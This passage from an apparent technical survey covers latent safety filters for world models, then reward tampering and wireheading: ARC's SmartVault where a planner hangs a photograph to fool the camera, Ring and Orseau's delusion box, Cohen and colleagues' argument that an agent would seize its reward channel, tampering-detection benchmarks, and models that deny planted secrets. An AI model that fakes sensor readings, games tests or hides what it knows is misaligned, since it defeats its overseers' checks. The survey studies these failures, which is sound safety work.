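With the wax, the images contain little evidence. Five colour-only networks would probably all learn the same average over hot and cool pans, so their predictions would agree. They might also treat the effects of temperature as random noise. *Position* (2025) gives a simple example of this, in which an ensemble with a systematic error overestimated the noise in its data and underestimated its own uncertainty. Seo and colleagues' filter subtracts the randomness that each network predicts, so it could discard the only sign that something is missing.

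Worst-case planning can help with prediction gaps. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) search a calibrated set of plausible next latent states for the one that looks most dangerous. They tested this on a simulated arm that slides one block onto another. Whether the block falls depends on differences too small for the cameras to resolve. One policy failed 56% of the time without a filter, 39% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 18% with theirs.

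The method works only if the real outcome lies inside the calibrated set. It also judges danger from the latent state. The search can find a spill even while the bottle is upright, because a spill has its own latent state, but it can't find overheated wax that looks like cooler wax, because that wax has no separate latent state.

### How much caution a latent state forces on a filter

A filter that can't tell a safe situation from an unsafe one has to allow both or refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measures how many safe actions are lost when a filter refuses both. The study sorts logged actions into groups with similar latent states and similar movements, and defines "overlap" as the share of safe actions whose group also contains an unsafe one.

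Suppose a robot has logged 100 safe actions and 20 unsafe ones, divided into two groups. One group contains 60 safe actions, and the other contains the remaining 40 safe actions and all 20 unsafe ones. A filter that gives one answer per group can refuse all the unsafe actions only by also refusing those 40 safe ones, so the overlap is 40%. The same counting proves that any such filter that accepts no unsafe action in the log must refuse a share of the safe actions at least as large as the overlap.

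The researchers compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that is visible to the camera and moves to a new place in each episode. They set every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| How the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted where the block is the hazard | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
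| To train a classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| To train the world model as well | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| To train a separate encoder for the filter | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%.

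The first design met its 2% limit overall but accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. It met the limit because most hazards were walls, whose danger it could assess from the ball's position and speed. An average guarantee can therefore hide a missing variable, just as average accuracy did with the wax. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first design never classified both scenes correctly, while the design with the separate encoder did so for 86% of the pairs.

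The overlap is more useful for comparing designs than as an absolute number. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, it falls to 37% for the separate encoder. The trained filters also don't have to give the same answer for every state in a group, which is how the first filter could refuse only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

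A separate encoder works for the block because the block is in the picture and only the world model's encoder discarded it. A separate encoder would not help with the wax, because the camera never recorded the temperature.

### Constraints given as images

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user change that definition while the robot is working by supplying an image of what to avoid. The encoder turns the image into a latent state, and the filter keeps the robot away from latent states that are too similar to it. During training, any image from the world model's recordings can serve as the forbidden one.

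When the filter used similarity in the original latent space, its balanced accuracy was only 76% in a simulation where a car had to avoid a place shown in an image. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained another network, the "failure projector", to make similarity reflect the distance between positions, which raised balanced accuracy to 94%. They then used labelled pairs of images to calibrate the threshold for being too similar.

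The researchers tested AnySafe on a physical robot that swept chocolates across a table, where a user could forbid one area and later choose another. They compared it with three ordinary filters, each trained for one fixed area. When the picture showed chocolates between two of those areas, only AnySafe detected the new danger.

This makes a gap easier to fix once somebody notices it, because the user can add a constraint without retraining the filter. But the method is designed for constraints that resemble images from the world model's training, and the projector needs detailed labels that define which similarities matter. A projector trained on the positions of chocolates might not recognise a broken plate as dangerous. A photograph of overheated wax would not help the colour-only robot either, because if wax at 70°C has the same latent state as the overheated wax, the filter must avoid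 both or neither.

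## When the planner can tamper with the sensors that report harm

In the wax experiment, the robot could not affect the infrared camera that supplied the failure labels. A planner that can act on the sensors people use to judge harm can change the reading instead of the outcome. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) cites a small real case in which a robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped it.

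### A diamond behind a camera

The best-known version of the problem is a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond with a large number of sensors and machines. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so they leave it to an AI.

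The AI is a planner with a learned world model, which Christiano and colleagues call the predictor. Given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor predicts what the camera will show next. People watch examples of predicted footage and label how good they look, and another network learns to reproduce those labels. That network is the safety specification, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted footage the network scores highly.

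Suppose the planner finds a plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and lets a thief walk out with the real one. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond, which satisfies the specification. The true-dynamics test gives the same result, because the real footage matches the forecast. This is the same kind of specification gap as the one at the plant whose inspectors were deceived about what it had released, except that in the vault the deception results from the planner's own choice of plan.

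More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors getting the answer from the predictor. The predictor could not have forecast the footage without accounting for the photograph, so its internal calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. The paper therefore considers adding a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

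People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. They might let a weak AI whose tricks are all obvious run the vault during training, and hope that the reporter will still answer correctly about plans nobody can follow. But at least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training.

The "direct translator" converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" ignores most of that model. It predicts what a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

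| Plan | What the camera shows | Where the diamond is | Direct translator: in the vault? | Human simulator: in the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | A diamond | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the door open | An empty pedestal | Gone | No | No |
| Leave the door open and hang a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | Gone | No | No |
| Leave the door open and hang a perfect photograph | A diamond | Gone | No | Yes |

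The training data can include the first three plans but not the last, because people would label the last one wrongly. If the labellers included it by mistake, the human simulator would match the wrong label and the direct translator would not. Any labelling error therefore favours the human simulator. If training produces that reporter, the planner is free to use the perfect photograph.

ARC later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has it. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. But a reporter might also earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant difference between the two worlds.

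The predictor may also hold less information than the thought experiment suggests. Once the photograph is up, the footage is the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so a network trained only to predict footage has to represent the photograph but not necessarily the theft. If its latent state omits the theft, it has the same problem as the cooking robot, whose latent state omitted the hazard. It is therefore better to ask "Does the footage show what is really in the room?" than "Where is the diamond?" Christiano and colleagues point out that an honest answer to the first question would be enough to reject the plan.

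### The delusion box

A decade earlier, theorists had studied agents that can falsify their own sensor readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave idealised agents with unlimited computing power a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's inputs. At every step the agent writes the program the box runs, so it can leave its observations unchanged or replace them with any others.

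An agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1 can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

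**P > 1 / (2 − r̄).**

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become that sure by exploring.

Two other types of agent also use the box. An agent whose goal is to receive a certain observation programs the box to show it, and an agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it wants observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and the output of its own program teaches it very little. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", since most of them are not rigorous proofs.

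The three agents that use the box all correctly predict what it will show. The flaw is in their goals, which refer to observations, while the designers cared about the world itself.

A deluded agent may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can rewrite. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-maximising agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it gets full reward for as long as its code stays intact.

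### Goals about the state behind the sensors

Designers could write goals about the world model's estimate of what is really there, rather than about observations, which the planner can corrupt by tampering with sensors. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes this for agents that learn their own world models. The agent infers a model from its history of actions and observations, then calculates utility (a score for how good an outcome is) from the model's hidden state.

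Hibbard's main example has three hidden on/off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them breaks it at random 1% of the time. The sensors show two of the variables, and the agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The agent can overwrite its sensor readings, but this doesn't raise its score, which depends on the third variable itself. Overwriting the readings would also make it miss the random breaks, and its guesses would drift towards 50% accuracy, so it leaves the sensors alone.

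This proof covers one small example, and Hibbard acknowledges that it does not cover a broad class of agents. The argument also depends on the example's randomness, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its sensors and so has no reason to protect them.

A planner with a goal of this kind would gain nothing from the photograph in the vault. But its designers can't say in advance which part of a learned model will represent the diamond. Hibbard proposes that they supply a description, such as text or images, for the agent to match to something in the model, and assumes that a matching algorithm exists. Matching by images could easily pick out the variable for "the camera shows a diamond", which would reintroduce the human simulator.

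The proposal also makes safety depend more on the world model. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the model has to be accurate, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

Even a correct match can fail later, when the agent replaces its model. De Blanc studied this problem with the corridor that turned out to have five squares instead of four. De Blanc notes that goals about observations avoid the problem, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes, but rejects such goals because the agent may manipulate the signal. A designer thus has to choose between goals that survive a change of model and goals that the agent can't satisfy by fooling its sensors.

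De Blanc's method of matching states that behave alike still faces this choice, because it counts what the sensors will show as part of a state's behaviour. Suppose the old model of the vault has two states, "diamond present, camera shows a diamond" and "diamond gone, camera shows an empty pedestal". The new model adds a third, "diamond gone, camera shows a photograph of it". The camera's output in this new state matches its output when the diamond is present, so the method would translate the new state as "diamond present" and give it the full score.

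### When reward is one of the predictions

Many agents start with no written goal and have to learn what produces the reward they receive after each action. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the "inner reward", which a person or device emits after judging the state of the world, from the observed reward, which is all the agent sees. The two are equal unless something alters the signal on its way to the agent.

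In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent in this position can never tell the message from what the message refers to. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article about the paper in The Conversation, explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to the agent, which acts to maximize its reward.

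The agent can form two world models. In one, the reward is the number on the box, and in the other, it is the number the camera records. Both fit every past reward perfectly, so the agent can't use past rewards to tell which model is right.

The agent can distinguish the two models with an experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent covers it with a piece of paper marked 1. Receiving a reward of 1 would refute the box model but not the camera model. No experiment could refute the camera model, on which the signal itself counts, because every reward reaches the agent as a signal.

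At the chemical plant, the rule was at fault for omitting gas Y, whatever the world model predicted. The specification has the same sort of fault here, because the designers wanted a good world but specified a high camera reading. This time the fault appears as a question about which world model is true, and the true one is dangerous. The reward does come from the camera, so an agent that learns this has improved its world model, and the improvement leads it to hold up the paper.

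Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would secure its camera against every possible threat and compete with people for the energy to do so. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the box model, that it can run the test at little loss to itself, and that it is capable enough to overpower people. The argument also applies only to agents that plan for future reward, not to a policy that training has shaped with rewards but that never predicts or pursues them.

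### The pessimistic agent

The robust planning methods from the early 2000s used the same reward function in every world model, so planning for the worst case over models did not account for uncertainty about the specification. If each model also predicts the reward, as in this set-up, the worst case covers different hypotheses about what the reward depends on.

Suppose the vault's planner receives rewards and assigns 95% probability to a model in which the rewards depend on the footage, and 5% to one in which they depend on the diamond.

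| Plan | Reward if it depends on the footage (95%) | Reward if it depends on the diamond (5%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Hang the perfect photograph | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

A planner that averages over the two models hangs the photograph, while one that plans for the worst case guards the diamond. Inverse reward design gets a similar result but needs a separately defined set of possible rewards, whereas here the world models already include the possibilities.

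Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that plans this way. It ranks its world models by posterior probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. In the vault example, β would have to be at least 0.95, or the agent would keep only the footage model. The agent hands a decision to a mentor, such as a human operator, when the mentor might do much better or when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help falls towards zero.

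Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. Take the true world model μ and make a copy, μ_E, that is identical except that the reward drops to zero forever once E happens. As long as E hasn't happened, both models predict the same things, so the data can't lower the probability of one relative to the other. If β is high enough for the agent to keep μ_E, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor. Over its whole lifetime,

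**P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),**

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of μ_E divided by w.

This would block plan C at a plant that had never released gas Y, even if nobody had thought of gas Y. One of the agent's models predicts that the first release will end all reward, and no past measurement contradicts that prediction. Worst-case planning can therefore cover part of a specification gap, provided that the models predict the reward.

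The drawback is extreme caution. If the true model has a prior of 10% and μ_E is a thousandth as likely, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.999999. With β that high, the agent also has to account for almost any other model in which something new ends all reward. The theorem protects against the first release of harmless steam in the same way as the first release of gas Y, because it applies to anything new, whether or not it is harmful.

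It gives no protection against harm that has happened before. If the plant has already vented gas Y, μ_E has already wrongly predicted a reward of zero. The mentor may also cause E, so people have to trust the mentor not to. And E has to be something a program could recognise from the agent's record of actions and observations. If a dangerous release and a harmless one leave the same record, the agent treats them alike.

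Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to sensor tampering only in an informal appendix, and write that they "do not claim to have settled this matter". The appendix relies on the agent keeping a benign model in which reward reflects how satisfied its operators are. If that model allows no exceptions, one mistyped reward would refute it, just as one wrong label favours the human simulator. The theorems also assume that the true model is among the candidates, and nobody can run the full agent except with very simple sets of models.

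### Experiments on detecting tampered measurements

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task of distinguishing cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases where it forecasts that the diamond will only appear to stay. This task is narrower than building an honest reporter. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets to test methods for it.

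One of them turns the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and lines of code by a "robber" and a "protector" then change it. Three measurements then check the contents' shine, their hardness, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". In a typical fake success, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness takes its place, and other code has rewritten the vault so that the shine and word checks always pass.

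The other three collections use an AI's business plans, in which it may deceive an auditor; texts edited according to a list of conditions; and programs that may pass their tests without being correct. For example, a function meant to add two numbers can return twice the first one and still pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Each collection has a "trusted" part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an "untrusted" part, where every measurement may be positive even though the result is bad. The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones, so the models are accurate predictors like the one in the vault. They then tried to turn each model into a detector of fake successes without using any true answers from the untrusted part.

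A detector's score is how often it rates a random real success above a random fake one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ARC's human simulator would score about 0.5, because it would rate both as real. The table also gives the same type of score for how well the model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

| Collection | Training examples | Predicting the measurements | Detecting fake successes |
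|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 0.93 | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Business plans | 3,825 | 0.91 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | 5,313 | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Programs and tests | 113,560 | 0.80 | The baselines did better than most new methods |

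The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true labels, which nobody would have in practice. This score was almost perfect for the business plans, so the text contained evidence of tampering, and the hard part was finding it without those labels. Some detectors trained only on trusted plans scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes above the real successes. The paper is inconsistent about whether the best methods came close to the ceiling for the diamond programs.

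The method that did best on the business plans looks for examples where the measurements disagree, such as a vault that is hard enough but doesn't shine. Something like tampering has probably happened in those cases, so the method trains a simple classifier to recognise them from the model's internal activity. It then flags cases where the measurements all agree but the internal activity looks similar. The method works only if some tampering is incomplete, because a planner that always fooled every sensor would leave no such examples to learn from.

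A larger weakness is that Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves and kept the data fixed, so no planner was searching for plans that would pass these detectors. Such a planner would favour tampering that the detectors miss, as in the earlier cases of search against a learned specification. The models were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Getting a model to report what it has registered

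More recent experiments have focused on the reporter's side of the problem, using language models that hold information they don't state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal activity.

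A follow-up by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used three families of models that act on a piece of knowledge but deny having it. Models in one family reply as if the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, which often led it to reveal the secret.

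These results are encouraging for ARC's idea because they show that researchers can still uncover a secret after a model falsely denies it. But the researchers had planted each secret and could check whether they had found it. In the vault, nobody would know whether the reporter's answer was right. A secret word is also easy to state in human terms, but whatever the predictor represents may not be.

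*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models report tampering they have registered. The researchers changed a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models gave lower probabilities to the text that followed the change (higher surprisal), but almost none reported that anyone had tampered with the answer. When they mentioned something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing.

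A monitor that read the surprisal would therefore have detected interference that questioning missed. It would not help in the vault, because the predictor assigns the photograph a high probability, which means low surprisal when it appears.

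## What formal results say about telling the two failures apart

The chemical plant's failures were easy to tell apart because the true dynamics and the actual harm were both known. If an engineer sees only that a planner preferred a bad plan, it is much harder to tell which failure occurred, because a wrong prediction and a wrong rule can produce the same preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this similarity by defining both failures in the same mathematical form.

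### Two definitions with the same shape

The paper covers Markov decision processes with a finite number of states and actions. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π. J depends on both the world model and the reward, so each definition varies one and holds the other fixed.

Two world models T and T′ are "exploitable" if, under the same reward, there are two policies π and π′ for which

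**J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).**

Two rewards R and R′ are "hackable" if the same thing happens under the same world model:

**J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).**

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the definition of "hackable". Under both definitions, two ways of scoring rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Neither definition requires that a planner would choose the worse policy.

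To apply them to the plant, suppose a plan's score is its value to the company minus 1,000 times the chance of a bad event. The bad event is either a violation of the rule on gas X or actual harm.

| World model | Bad event | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rule violation | 59 | 98 | 90 | 80 |
| True dynamics | Rule violation | 59 | −200 | 90 | 80 |
| Original | Actual harm | 59 | 98 | −910 | 80 |
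| True dynamics | Actual harm | 59 | −200 | −910 | −120 |

If the score penalises rule violations, plan B ranks above plan A under the original model but below it under the true dynamics, so the two models are exploitable. Under the true dynamics, plan C ranks above plan A if the score penalises rule violations but below it if the score penalises actual harm, so the two rewards are hackable.

The definitions are precise, but they don't give plan D a single cause, because the label depends on what the engineer holds fixed. The model's error about the tank reverses the order of plans A and D if the score penalises actual harm, but not if it penalises rule violations.

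### Why an imperfect model almost always reverses something

The paper's main theorem is that two world models are exploitable on any rich enough set of policies if they rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the same theorem for rewards.

A set of policies is rich enough if it contains a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set. This is true of the set of all policies, the set of policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Restricting a planner to high-scoring or predictable policies therefore does not prevent reversals.

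The proof represents a policy by the probability of each action in each state. A policy's score under each world model is a ratio of two polynomials in these probabilities, so it varies smoothly. At any policy, each model's score rises fastest in some direction. If the two directions differ, some small change in the probabilities raises one score and lowers the other, so the models rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the smoothness of the scores implies that the two models rank all policies in the same order, a case the theorem excludes.

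This warning is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The reversed policies may differ by only a thousandth of a point, and the planner may choose neither. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

The theorem also does not cover a planner that chooses from a fixed list, like the plant's four plans. Skalse and colleagues showed that for almost any finite list of policies and any reward, a second reward exists that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. For example, it can give equal scores to two policies that the original reward ranks differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small missing condition to that result and shows that the result has no counterpart for world models.

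The example behind this is less worrying than it sounds. An agent moves between two rooms, each with one action that earns reward and one that doesn't. The list of policies has one that always takes the rewarded action, one that never does, and one that does so in only one of the rooms. Every possible world model ranks these three policies in the same, correct order. The example shows that a harmlessly different model is not guaranteed to exist, but only because no model of these rooms could mislead the planner.

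### Redescribing a model error as a bad reward

Both failures reverse the ranking of two policies, so one might be a special case of the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this in one direction. Whenever a world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some reward produces the same reversal under the true dynamics.

The construction counts how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The new reward for a state and action is the count for the policy ranked higher under the faulty model, minus the count for the other policy. The higher-ranked policy then always scores higher, because the difference between the two scores is a sum of squares.

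Suppose that, in reality, plan A runs the plant slowly for ten hours, while plan B runs it fast for ten hours and sends gas X to the fence for three of them. Ignoring the lower weight on later visits, the construction gives these rewards:

| State of the plant | Hours under plan A | Hours under plan B | New reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running slowly | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Running fast, clean air at the fence | 0 | 7 | +7 |
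| Running fast, gas X at the fence | 0 | 3 | +3 |

Plan A scores 10 × −10 = −100, and plan B scores 7 × 7 + 3 × 3 = 58. A planner with perfect predictions and this reward would choose plan B over plan A, as the planner with the faulty wind model did.

But the new reward is higher when gas reaches the fence, which the plant's actual rule was written to prevent. It produces the same choice but is a false explanation of it. An engineer who believed the explanation would rewrite a correct rule and leave the wind model unchanged.

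The construction also reproduces only one reversed pair, not the model's whole ranking. A plan that keeps the plant closed never enters any of these states, so it scores 0 under the new reward and ranks above plan A. The faulty wind model correctly ranks plan A higher, with a score of 59 against 0 for a closed plant. The engineer also could not use the construction to find the fault, because the counts come from the true dynamics.

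The reverse direction fails, as the paper shows with a counterexample. One reward function gives reward for every press of a left button, and the other for every press of a right button. The two functions rank a policy that always presses left and a policy that always presses right in opposite orders. No world model can reverse either ranking, because the reward doesn't depend on what the buttons do.

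The asymmetry between the two failures is real, but it comes from a narrow case, because this counterexample requires policies that ignore the state. Suppose instead that one policy presses left only in the kitchen and another presses left only in the hall. How much each earns from the left button then depends on how much time it spends in each room, so a faulty model of how the agent moves between rooms can rank the two policies in the wrong order.

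### How far ahead a planner can look

The next question in the paper is when reversals stay small. Two models are called ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that the first scores more than ε higher than the second under one model and more than ε lower under the other. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, a tolerance of ε = 1 equals the most an agent can earn in one step.

The answer depends on how far ahead the planner looks. A discount factor γ makes each step count γ times as much as the step before, so the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon. It also depends on the model error δ, the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any event at the next step, over all states and actions. Models are never ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most

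**H = ( (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2.**

For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 steps when the model error δ is 1%, and 1 + 1/0.01 = 101 steps when it is 0.01%. Making the model 100 times as accurate lets the planner look only about ten times as far ahead.

The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how wrong a model can be about any policy's total reward. In its tightest form, the limit at horizon h is

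**B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).**

A reversal larger than ε in both directions can occur only if the errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so no such reversal is possible while B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 | Largest reversal at horizon 11 | Largest reversal at horizon 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
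| 1% | 11 | 1.00 | 50.5 |
| 0.1% | 32.6 | 0.11 | 9.2 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The largest reversals can happen. For example, a room pays 1 per step and has two buttons. One is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of dropping the agent into a pit, where it earns nothing from then on. If a model swaps the two buttons, its next-step probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point. But at horizon 101, the safe button is worth 101 and the risky one 50.5, and the model ranks the risky one higher.

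Most errors do much less damage than the bound allows. In one of the paper's examples at horizon 10, a model with an error of 14% ranks the tested policies correctly, though the bound allows a reversal of 5.58. In another, with an error of 64%, the reversal is 4.35 and the bound is 8.52.

If the model rates the worse policy slightly higher, a planner can lose more than the tolerance ε without this counting as an ε-exploit. But the true difference between the policies can't exceed 2B, so within the safe horizon a planner that follows the model loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy.

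δ is difficult in practice because it is a maximum over every state and action. At the plant, the wind model estimated a 0.2% chance of a violation under plan B, when the actual chance was 30%. If each run of the plant is one step, δ is at least 0.298 and the safe horizon is under three runs, however good the model is in other weather.

The safe horizon also gives no information about the reward. It grows without limit as δ falls to zero, so a planner with a perfect model can plan over any horizon and still prefer plan C.

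### What choices reveal

These theorems compare models and rewards that are already written down. But an observer often sees only what a system chooses and must infer what it predicted and what it valued. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem in people as state-dependent utility.

Decision theory usually assumes that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) showed that if the utility of a prize can depend on which state of the world occurs, choices reveal only the product of probability and utility, not each one separately.

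Suppose two planners face a choice between venting the plant's gas Y and paying to treat it. Venting has a 10% chance of making a neighbour ill, which the people responsible would count as a loss of 100.

| Planner | Chance of illness | Loss from illness | Expected loss from venting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong-loss planner | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong-risk planner | 1% | 100 | 1 |

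If treatment costs 2, both planners vent the gas, although treating it would be better. If treatment costs 0.50, both treat it. They make the same decision at every price, but the wrong-loss planner has a flawed specification and the wrong-risk planner has a flawed world model.

A bet could help tell the two failures apart by revealing a planner's probabilities, provided that money is worth the same to the planner whether or not anyone is ill. Under that assumption, a contract that pays 5 if a neighbour falls ill is worth 0.50 to a planner that puts the chance at 10%, and 0.05 to one that puts it at 1%. The assumption often fails for people, since a person facing a hospital bill has more use for money.

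Suppose the wrong-risk planner counts every gain and loss ten times as heavily if someone falls ill, and 10/11 as heavily if nobody does. Its probabilities for those two events are a tenth and 11/10 of the wrong-loss planner's, so the factors cancel:

**probability × utility = (probability × c) × (utility / c).**

The two planners now also agree about every bet. More choices of the same kind will never distinguish them, because every choice depends on the products.

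### Goals that fit any behaviour

The problem gets worse if the observer can't assume that the system maximises anything. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn about a person's goals from perfect knowledge of the person's policy and environment. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward and a decision procedure. The decision procedure turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs.

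Any reward fits any policy, because the decision procedure might ignore the reward. Here are three accounts of an operator who always vents gas Y:

| Decision procedure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for venting, 0 for anything else |
| Always vents, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for venting, 0 for anything else |

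A fourth account is that the operator wants the neighbours to be healthy but wrongly believes that gas Y is harmless. All four accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching the operator for longer won't show which one is correct.

Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that preferring the simplest doesn't break the tie here. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the three in the table need hardly anything more, so they are always among the simplest.

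Simplicity isn't even enough to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite. If we take the correct account of a person, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the decision procedure reverse it again before using it, the behaviour is the same and the program is only a few symbols longer.

They also argue that a sensible account of a human is more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For instance, it would need to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on it, but it does assume a programming language that can express a change of sign briefly.

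A mistake about the reward could cause a large loss. Whatever an observer does for the person, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that observation alone can't supply them.

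Engineers can supply some of them for a planner they built. The plant's engineers wrote their planner's search, so they know it picks the most valuable plan that passes the check. That rules out the account in which the planner minimises its reward. Nobody wrote a decision procedure for a policy trained as a single network, so the ambiguity is much harder to remove.

### Evidence other than choices

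Both results assume an observer who sees only behaviour, but engineers are rarely that limited. If a planner has a separate world model, they can compare its predictions with events. Suppose the log shows that the wrong-loss planner predicted a 10% chance of illness per release and the wrong-risk planner predicted 1%. Over 100 releases, the first prediction implies about ten illnesses and the second about one. Engineers can count the actual illnesses to find out which prediction is wrong, without looking at what either planner chose.

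Engineers can also change a prediction and see what the planner does. If they set the chance of illness to 10% in both planners, the wrong-loss planner will still pay only up to 1 for treatment. The wrong-risk planner, in its simple form where money always has the same value, will pay up to 10. The change corrects the wrong-risk planner's choices, which shows that its prediction was at fault.

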